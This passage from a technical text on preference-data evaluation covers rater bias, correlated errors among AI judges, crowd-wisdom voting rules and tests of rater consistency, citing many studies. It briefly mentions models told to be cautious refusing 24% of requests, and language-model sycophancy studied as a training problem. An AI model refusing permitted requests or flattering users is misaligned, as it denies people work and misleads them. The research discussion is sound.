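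Editing the text itself is harder, because changing one feature tends to change others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers then marked the errors in the answers. But the cautious models also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and their other answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

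The researchers therefore checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive answers. They also saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers saw fewer. This is good evidence that tone misled the crowdworkers about accuracy, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

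More recent experiments control the content more closely. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add a feature to a response and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any general effect of rewriting applied to both. People and models both favoured lists. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of pairs.

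Other designs avoid rewriting or check its effects:

- *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven biases in AI judges. For four of them, including prestige, it adds information around the answer and leaves the answer's text identical. For length, tone and authority it uses rewrites, and a check with human raters found no measurable change in perceived quality.
- *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens a response by repeating its own sentences. Since the repetition adds nothing, preferring the longer version is an error under almost any target.
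- *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits differences in length when it tests other features. The rejected response may be at most twice as long as the chosen one, which still leaves room for length to have some effect.

A developer should also keep both versions equally free of errors. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which alters only spelling and punctuation, warns that such noise can make AI judges report biases that are not there. As a safeguard, the developer can include some pairs with a harmless edit, such as a rewrite that keeps the same length and tone, and subtract any shift it produces.

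A shift in ratings shows that a feature influenced the raters, but not whether it should have. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated in conversations with 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to get higher ratings. But length counted for less with people whose written feedback asked for shorter answers, even when that feedback came from an earlier conversation, and for more with people who asked for longer ones.

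For these people, the effect of length seems to be at least partly a preference. The study is observational, so it does not show how much of the effect came from length itself. The raters' general priorities, such as valuing factual answers or creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length, which suggests asking raters about the specific feature.

A negative result also has limits. It covers only the features that the developer thought to edit, so it leaves shared misconceptions undetected.

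### Comparing votes with a trusted set

A trusted set can reveal a mistake that nobody thought to look for. To build one, the developer draws a random sample of items and has a trusted source label them, such as a set of tests for code, or specialists with time to check the literature for medical claims. The developer then marks each vote right or wrong against these labels and checks how often unanimous verdicts are wrong, how strongly the raters' errors correlate, and whether the errors favour a particular feature or answer.

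Kohli's panel of nine AI judges shows why unanimous verdicts need checking. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong by the reference labels. With independent errors, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The errors also favored one label, "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine judges got wrong but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole sample. Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

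*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with scores on a rubric. Preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the parts of the rubric that matter most for safety. If the goal is clinical safety, this suggests that raters tend to agree on the worse answer.

#### Error correlation among AI judges

Hossain and colleagues carried out one of the most detailed studies of this kind. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five open-weight models (which anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. The error correlation of 0.21 mentioned earlier comes from this panel's judgments of 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with reference labels. With that correlation, the panel provides about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

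They also tested frontier models from different companies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the RewardBench pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The table compares several panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences.

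| Panel | RewardBench: accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 |

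Accuracy here is the average for individual judges. A panel with highly correlated errors can still be useful if its judges are accurate, because they have few errors to share. On RewardBench, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, which had a much higher effective number.

The study does not establish why frontier models share so many errors. Some items may be hard for all of them. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty as measured by the other frontier models, the average correlation between two frontier judges on RewardBench fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. A brief round of preference training did not raise the correlation among three smaller models, but that experiment was too small to rule out preference training as a cause.

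Using judges from different companies does not reliably reduce shared errors. On RewardBench, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shopping, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Even so, its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Developers should therefore measure the correlation on their own task.

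#### When shared errors change a conclusion

Ignoring shared errors can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, and an analyst tests whether one set of responses is significantly better than another. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote, which for the main panel is about 2.85 times the estimate that assumes independence. The analyst can avoid the problem by combining the votes on each pair and treating the 100 pairs as the observations.

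Hossain and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of resampled sets of 100 pairs. In RewardBench's Focus category, the test that pooled all the votes found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, and the test that counted pairs found one in 52%. In 28% of the sets, only the pooled test found one, which was the worst case among the categories. This happened in 22% of the sets for factuality and at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

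#### Errors shared by most judges or by a subgroup

The overall correlation does not show which judges fail together. Most of a panel may make the same mistake, or a few judges may share a weakness that sometimes changes the majority verdict. Hossain and colleagues designed a filter for each situation. Both rank pairs by how trustworthy the majority verdict on each seems and keep the highest-ranked ones, without changing any votes.

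CorrFilter is a proposed method for handling errors that most judges share. It scores each pair by the square root of the effective number of judges who voted with the majority. A pair with eight majority judges correlated at 0.5 would score about 1.3, while a pair with six correlated at 0.1 would score 2. CorrFilter would therefore rank the second pair higher, although fewer judges agreed on it.

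For errors in a subgroup, the researchers use a bias-cluster filter, which counts only the supporters outside the vulnerable group. If eight judges support a verdict but five of them have a strong position bias, the verdict scores 3. If only two had that bias, it would score 6. The order-swapping test described above is one way to identify the vulnerable judges.

To test the filters, the researchers took 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and reversed some of the reference labels. In the subgroup case, they chose pairs where judges with a strong position bias backed one response, and labeled that response wrong. Each method kept the same number of pairs. The table shows how often the majority verdict was right on the pairs each method kept.

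| Labels reversed | At least 75% of judges agree | CorrFilter | Bias-cluster filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 79.1% | 75.8% | 81.4% |

The bias-cluster filter helped, but the test introduced the kind of error the filter was designed for. More surprisingly, among the pairs on which the filters worked, the correlation between judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as the share of reversed labels rose to 20%. An analyst looking only at the votes would have estimated the effective number of independent judges at 6.0 instead of 3.4. The panel seemed more independent as its majority verdicts became less reliable, so a low correlation between votes is no substitute for trusted labels.

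Evidence for CorrFilter is weaker. The researchers excluded their controlled test of errors shared by most judges from the main comparison because the clean and biased versions had shown the responses in different orders. When errors were only weakly shared, both filters did slightly worse than requiring 75% agreement.

Vulnerable subgroups also appeared in unaltered data. The majority was wrong on 319 RewardBench pairs, and removing one cluster of similar judges corrected the result on 104 of them. This count doesn't include any pairs where removing those judges would have made a correct majority wrong.

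A developer should keep the plain majority vote unless another voting rule agrees better with trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose a voting rule using about 100 trusted labels from each dataset. On eight factuality datasets, it chose the plain majority vote every time.

#### When the trusted labels use another standard

The safety results in the table show that errors on a trusted set can be hard to interpret. GPT, Claude and Grok fell from 92% accuracy on RewardBench to 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and their error correlation was 0.60. They may share a bias about safety, or they may apply a common standard that differs from the one behind the reference labels. Their developers all train them to handle risky requests, and may have settled on similar ideas about when refusing is better than answering carefully.

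A simple calculation shows that a difference in standards could produce numbers like these. Suppose three judges share a safety standard that conflicts with the reference labels on 25% of pairs. Each judge also slips independently on 10% of pairs and votes against its own standard. Measured against the reference, each judge would be right on

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

of pairs. Any two would be wrong together on

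0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 21%

of pairs. This gives an error correlation of (0.21 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57, close to the measured value. The same figures would result if the reference were right and the judges shared a mistake on that 25% of pairs.

To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to read the pairs on which all three judges disagreed with the reference. If the judges overlooked a dangerous instruction, they made an error. If they noticed it and still preferred a partial answer to a refusal, the disagreement is about policy, and the developer has to decide which policy to target.

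Random mistakes in the trusted labels matter less than systematic bias. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of their trusted labels at random, the average error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. They warn that a systematic bias in the labels could distort the estimate. If the trusted source shares the raters' bias, the test will count their shared errors as correct answers.

### Bringing in raters with different information

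Without trusted labels, a developer can have the same responses rated by better-informed or more careful raters. The developer can randomly assign raters to work as usual or with sources to check, recruit specialists, or pay for time and care instead of speed. If the verdict changes, the original agreement depended partly on the first group's lack of sources, expertise, time or care. If the new group agrees with the first, that adds little evidence unless the new group is less susceptible to the suspected bias relative to its ability to detect the truth.

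*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to help crowdworkers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. More careful raters had supplied trusted labels. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict, and different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of its work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

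On these sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Most of the improvement came from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the fact-checker was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

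Showing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86% on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, these raters did significantly worse than raters without help. A developer who gave every rater an AI verdict could therefore create a shared bias while testing for one. It is safer to give raters the sources and let them reach their own conclusions.

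Practice also seems to help. In a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, individual accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues found that in that round the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, reduced it.

Tools do not always give raters new information. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares people who checked AI answers using only a PDF with people who also had automated support. Those with support were faster, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If a tool leaves the verdicts unchanged, the developer should check whether it helped raters find anything new before concluding that the original agreement was sound.

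Changing task requirements may have only a small effect on accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels that an AI model had suggested. They were right 68% of the time when they had to supply corrections and 66% when they did not. People with a less favourable attitude to AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. A panel of AI enthusiasts could therefore share a bias that more careful instructions would not remove, and adding some sceptics would help expose it.

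Experts are the obvious choice for a second panel, but their disagreement with lay raters does not always show that the lay raters were wrong. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a study in which 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared literary passages by human and AI writers. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers more often chose the AI's.

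The general readers chose badly if the target is what an MFA-trained reader would admire, but their choices are correct by definition if the target is what the public enjoys. The trained readers agreed with each other more than the general readers did (0.41 versus 0.08, where 0 is chance). Their higher agreement could come from skill at recognising good prose or from the conventions that writing programmes teach.

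In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 82.7% of expert verdicts on writing quality favoured the human text over the AI text, compared with 44.0% of lay verdicts. When the AI models were further trained on a particular author's work, the gap shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The paper suggests that this training may have removed clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. It remains unclear whether the experts disliked the phrases themselves or the AI authorship they inferred from them.

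*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models readers as giving different weights to the features of a text. One group, made up mostly of lay readers, prioritizes accessibility and rich language. Under this model, two groups can read a passage equally well and still rank it differently.

### Asking raters to predict each other's answers

If some raters know the truth and also know that most people get it wrong, their predictions about other raters can reveal the majority's error. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a voting rule based on this idea. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

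Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The correct answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, only about a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The students had predicted that just 23% would say no. The rule selects "no" because it was more common than they predicted.

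To see why this works, suppose everyone believes that 33% of people would say no if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 10% would say no if it were. They start out thinking the two cases equally likely, and each person has a hunch that serves as evidence. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Someone with a hunch for "no" now thinks there is a 77% chance that Philadelphia is not the capital. They predict that 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 28%, will say no.
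2. Someone with a hunch for "yes" puts that chance at 43%, and predicts that about 20% will say no.
3. If Philadelphia is in fact not the capital, 33% have the first hunch and 67% have the second. The average prediction is about 22%, well below the actual 33%.

Nobody is certain of the answer, so everyone predicts a share of "no" votes between 10% and 33%. The true share is at one end of that range, so the correct answer is always more popular than predicted. If Philadelphia were the capital, only 10% would vote "no", and "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

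MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. A developer could use it on factual pairs by asking raters which response is more accurate and what share of other raters will agree. If the vote differed from the predictions, the developer would have a reason to check the pair. The rule would not help if every rater relied on length and none knew the facts, because there would be no better-informed minority to detect.

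#### Results with language models

The rule has done less well with AI judges. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper on combining language models that has the same title as the work on annotator groups mentioned earlier. They estimated from past answers how often one model gives a particular answer when another model does, rather than asking the models for predictions.

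In a simulation with four models and two possible answers, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. Ai and colleagues suggest that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, so the rule has fewer shared errors to correct. Another likely reason is that the estimates of how others will answer are averaged over many questions. A person who knows about Harrisburg can expect others to get that question wrong, but averaging hides mistakes that are specific to one question.

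Ai and colleagues also proved that majority voting gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. Their main proof assumes conditional independence, as Dawid–Skene does, and a shared bias violates that assumption. The inverse version of the rule they propose raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.2% to 73.3% with four fairly strong models. On multiple-choice questions where at least two of the four models had picked the same wrong answer, its accuracy was only 18.7%, compared with 17.2% for majority voting.

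In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling on five benchmarks whose answers a program could not easily check. Polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute used to get a single answer.

#### Rewarding sincere answers

The surprisingly popular rule is closely related to the Bayesian truth serum, an earlier method of Prelec's for encouraging people to answer honestly. It gives each respondent a score. For someone who gives answer *k* and predicts that a share *y*_j of people will give each answer *j*, the score is

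ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j),

where *x* is the actual share and *ȳ* is the group's average prediction (a geometric mean). The first term rewards an answer that is more common than predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the Philadelphia example, using 23% as the average prediction, "no" earns about 0.36 from the first term and "yes" about −0.14.

The method assumes that respondents share the same starting beliefs about how views are distributed and treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes brief answers will then expect that preference to be more common than others predict. In a large group where everyone else responds honestly, that person's best strategy is to be honest too.

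*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score as a training reward for language models, aiming to make them less likely to tell users what they want to hear. The serum could similarly discourage raters of preference data from guessing what the developer wants. But it would not remove a bias that raters hold sincerely, because a rater who honestly believes that longer answers are more accurate has no reason to change their vote.

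#### Why surprising popularity does not settle a value question

The surprisingly popular rule has no clear meaning when raters are reporting what they want. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm reply and 40% a brief one. If they predict on average that 30% will choose the brief reply, the rule selects it because it is more popular than predicted. If they predict 50%, the rule selects the warm reply. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the selection changes only because they misjudged how common each preference is in a different direction.

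In the Philadelphia example, people's hunches were evidence about a fact that did not depend on their beliefs, whereas preferring brevity is not evidence that brevity is correct. If the goal is to learn what this group wants, the 60% to 40% vote already shows it, and the rule could replace the majority's choice with the minority's for no good reason.

Predictions therefore can't show whether a minority knows more or has different preferences. On a panel of ten, three pharmacists might expect the others to share a popular misconception about a drug, or three people who like brevity might expect the others to prefer detail. In either case, if the panel predicts that 20% will vote as these three do, their answer is surprisingly popular because 30% actually vote for it.

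*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* suggests using the rule for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. That would make sense if some panellists can recognise merit that others miss, but not if "better" means only what people enjoy, because then there is no correct answer to find.

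## Testing whether disagreement is noise, ambiguity or a difference in values

When seven of ten raters prefer a detailed reply and three prefer a brief one, the three may have voted at random, read the prompt differently or valued brevity. The developer has to go back to the raters to find out which.

### Repeating the same question

A rater who judges the same pair twice shows whether their answer is stable. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what this adds to anonymous votes in which every rater has to pick a response. If the votes on a pair split evenly, any of these situations could be the cause:

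| Situation | Two raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier vote | Raters who would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from day to day | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Having raters judge the same items more than once can reveal lasting disagreement between them, because raters agree with their own earlier judgments more than with each other's only when the disagreement is lasting. The form also needs a "no preference" option to distinguish a changeable preference from the lack of one.

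Saravanan and colleagues prove that subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the amount of disagreement due to stable differences between raters. Suppose two randomly chosen raters disagree on 42% of judgments, and raters who see a pair again reverse their choice 30% of the time. Stable differences then account for the remaining 12 points, or about 29% of the disagreement.

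This calculation assumes that raters' leanings do not change between rounds and that the second answer does not depend on the first. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will make noise look like a lasting difference. Raters who have no preference and always pick the response on the left will have the same effect, unless the developer reverses the order in the second round.

Saravanan and colleagues derive a rule from their result. If many raters have no preference, the developer should ask more questions or let them abstain. Otherwise, the developer should personalise the model if persistent disagreement is high and average out the noise if it is low. In simulations where all three situations produced the same votes, a rule based on votes alone did little better than chance. Repeats and abstentions each helped with some cases, but only using both reliably identified all three.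 Because the simulated raters satisfied the theory's assumptions, these results confirm the mathematics but do not show how well the rule works on people.

Classifying a single pair also takes a lot of data. If the true values lie 0.1 from the rule's cutoffs, the formal guarantee of 95% confidence requires about 15,000 repeats and 61,000 ordinary votes. This is a worst-case bound, but a real project might have only a handful of repeats per pair. It makes more sense to average the gap over many pairs of one kind, such as all those with prompts asking for medical advice.

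People sometimes reverse their own judgments of AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had originally called a response "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%), though a difference of that size could be chance in so small a sample. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study cannot show how much disagreement would persist between people.

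Other raters are individually consistent but differ from each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but the correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.45 for meaning and 0.47 overall, compared with 0.69 for form. This suggests stable differences between people, but we can't calculate their size by subtracting a change in points from a correlation.

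AI judges also give inconsistent judgments across repeated runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, even the most reliable judge it tested gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A developer who runs each judge once may therefore mistake this variation for a difference in viewpoint between models.

Few projects check whether disagreement comes from noise, ambiguity or a difference in values. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology research, reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

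Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater a random 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 a judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. A rater who makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from about 58% to 92%.

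### What unstable answers can mean

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who did not read the response.
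- A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may not yet be firm.

They applied this scheme to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI responses on a scale from 1 to 100. They looked for cases where someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 44:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from the same person |
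|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but not firm | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection is not good | 63 and 85 |

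These percentages cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that 57% of all ratings lack a preference behind them. The researchers also had to judge which type each case was. They classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar exchange as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason for a preference. Someone else might think the person who gave the greeting a 10 did have a preference, perhaps because they were tired of canned replies.

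An unstable answer to a question of values may also reflect a real conflict within the rater. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models each person as having several priorities that can favor different answers. On this view, someone who gives the reply about Kanye West an 87 one day and a 54 the next may value both balance and directness, and averaging the two scores would hide that conflict.

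Ghafouri and colleagues used a different test on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording, and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. In 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points out of 100, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

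Averages can hide this instability. Two versions of a question about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The averages were close because some raters scored the first version higher and others scored the second higher.

However, not everyone would call those two prompts equivalent. One includes an assurance that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other has no such assurance and includes a request for "detailed steps". A rater with firm views could reasonably find the second more harmful. Here, one researcher decided that the prompts were equivalent. A developer who runs this test should have several people confirm that the prompts mean the same thing before blaming the raters.

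### When a noise filter removes a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and inconsistency correlated with mean harm score at −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is skewed towards permissiveness rather than random.

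That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so they grouped different prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. They took a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

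Suppose that of five prompts about self-harm, three seek safety information and two seek instructions. A strict rater gives all five a 90. A second rater gives the safety requests a 10 and the instruction requests a 90. The strict rater's ratio is zero, while the second rater's could easily be near 1. The second rater also looks more permissive, with an average of 42. Yet each might repeat their scores exactly a week later. The second rater looks inconsistent only because they draw a distinction that the strict rater ignores.

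Noise could also produce some of the correlation. Someone who thinks a prompt deserves 95 out of 100 can err by at most 5 points upward but by much more downward, so careless ratings of dangerous prompts will average lower. This would explain the result only if most prompts were near the harmful end of the scale.

The filter may well remove both noise and a permissive viewpoint, and it is impossible to tell from these ratings how much of each. Collecting repeat ratings could help separate the two. If the removed raters gave the same low scores to the same prompts a second time, the filter would be deleting a viewpoint. Until someone checks, it is risky to use this ratio to exclude people from decisions about what counts as harmful.

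The published figure of 18.6% may overstate how many verdicts flip when inconsistent raters are removed. In the paper's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts together come to 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

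Inconsistency and disagreement seem to have partly different sources. *PluriHarms* found that raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxicity, help explain systematic disagreement about harm, especially in combination with the content of the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same traits hardly predict which raters are inconsistent, so a developer cannot screen those raters out by their background.

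A reliability score can also penalise annotators who consistently hold a minority view. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines how often annotators agree with themselves and how often they agree with others. Someone who always repeats their own answers but belongs to a minority will score lower on the second measure. When the goal is to learn what people value, it is better to keep the two figures separate and judge reliability by self-agreement alone.

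### Asking raters to review their own reasons

Repeated ratings show that an answer is unstable but not that it was wrong. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by having people reconsider their reasons for judging that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons for every item, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

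In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether it followed that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that it did, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this reason. Two others had answered that the text gives only a low price and no upper limit, and everyone accepted their reasons.

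Before the review, the 500 items had 878 distinct labels between them. The annotators withdrew 129 of these, or about 15%, leaving an average of 1.5 labels per item. Agreement beyond chance rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Many apparent differences of opinion were therefore mistakes, but much of the disagreement remained. These proportions would probably differ in other data, because the items came from a collection that people had already found hard to agree on.

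When the researchers instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose further, to 0.69. This doesn't make peer review the better test, because a majority of peers will also reject a sound reason that only one person has noticed, such as the privacy risk that one evaluator saw and her colleagues missed. For 60% of the rejected reasons for the "neither" label, the annotator who gave the reason stood by it but the peers rejected it. Someone would have to read those reasons to find out who was right.

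A rater might write that they chose a longer response because "it covers more points". If they later read that the extra points repeat earlier ones, they might withdraw that reason. A rater who wrote that they enjoy detailed answers would probably stand by theirs. Before deleting anything, the developer should check that the rater withdrew the choice and not just the wording of the reason, since people can make a sensible choice and explain it badly.

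Reviewing reasons takes far more time than repeating ratings. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items over both rounds, or roughly five minutes per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the same errors. GPT-4 performed best but did not match humans, and standard error-detection methods did considerably worse. The procedure seems more practical for a sample of the pairs that raters disagree on than for a whole dataset.

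### Finding where the variation comes from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the reviews from VariErr to ask whether an entire task has one right answer per item or several. Their model splits the variation in the judges' verdicts into parts. For a reason written by a labeller about an item, the log-odds that a judge accepts it are

constant + item effect + labeller effect + judge effect + labeller–judge pair effect.

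The item effect is low if an item attracts reasons that everybody finds hard to accept. The labeller effect measures how convincing a person's reasons are in general, and the judge effect measures how readily a person accepts reasons. The pair effect measures how much more or less often a particular judge accepts a particular labeller's reasons than the other effects predict.

Chew and colleagues propose that if there is one shared truth, the item effects should vary much more than the others, and that if people have their own stable truths, the labeller and pair effects should vary much more than the item effects. The table converts the published estimates into acceptance rates to show the size of each source of variation. It gives the rates one standard deviation below and above average, starting from a typical rate of about 91%.

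| Source | Variance | Acceptance rate, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

These results fit neither of the proposed patterns. The largest variance is between judges, meaning some people were stricter than others regardless of who wrote the reason. The labellers barely differed, and the pair effects varied much less than the item effects. Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the data are closer to individual truths, because judges differ persistently and some pairs of people align more than others.

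They also rely on a separate model of how often labellers rejected their own reasons, in which the variance was 1.41 between labellers and almost zero between items. But the labeller and the judge are the same person here, so a strict judge will reject more of their own reasons too. The variance between labellers could therefore reflect differences in strictness instead of different ideas about what the sentences mean.

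Ambiguous items provide better evidence. People were less likely to withdraw their own labels on these items, with odds about 0.68 times those on other items. If the disagreement had been mostly due to carelessness, we would expect more withdrawals. This is only moderate evidence against carelessness, because the researchers defined ambiguity partly from the annotations themselves.

The study had thousands of judgments but only four judges, which seriously limits its estimate of how much judges vary. Even if we knew each judge's strictness exactly, a standard 95% interval for the variance in the wider population would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, or from roughly 0.4 to 16. Judges in general could therefore vary less than items do, or far more. The 16 labeller–judge pairs also include four in which people judged their own reasons, so some of the pair effect may come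 from how people treat their own work.

The diagnostic could be useful for preference data with more raters. Thirty raters who reviewed each other's reasons would give a far better estimate of the pair effect, and might reveal groups who consistently accept each other's reasoning. Finding such groups would not prove that they hold different values. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may align because they share a shortcut, such as relying on how many words two sentences have in common, or expertise that others lack.

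### Too few ratings or a settled split

A divided vote may also result from a small sample. If three of five raters prefer a response, the share of similar people who prefer it could plausibly be from 23% to 88%. If 300 of 500 prefer it, the range is 56% to 64%. The observed share is 60% in both cases, but only the larger sample shows that the population is divided.

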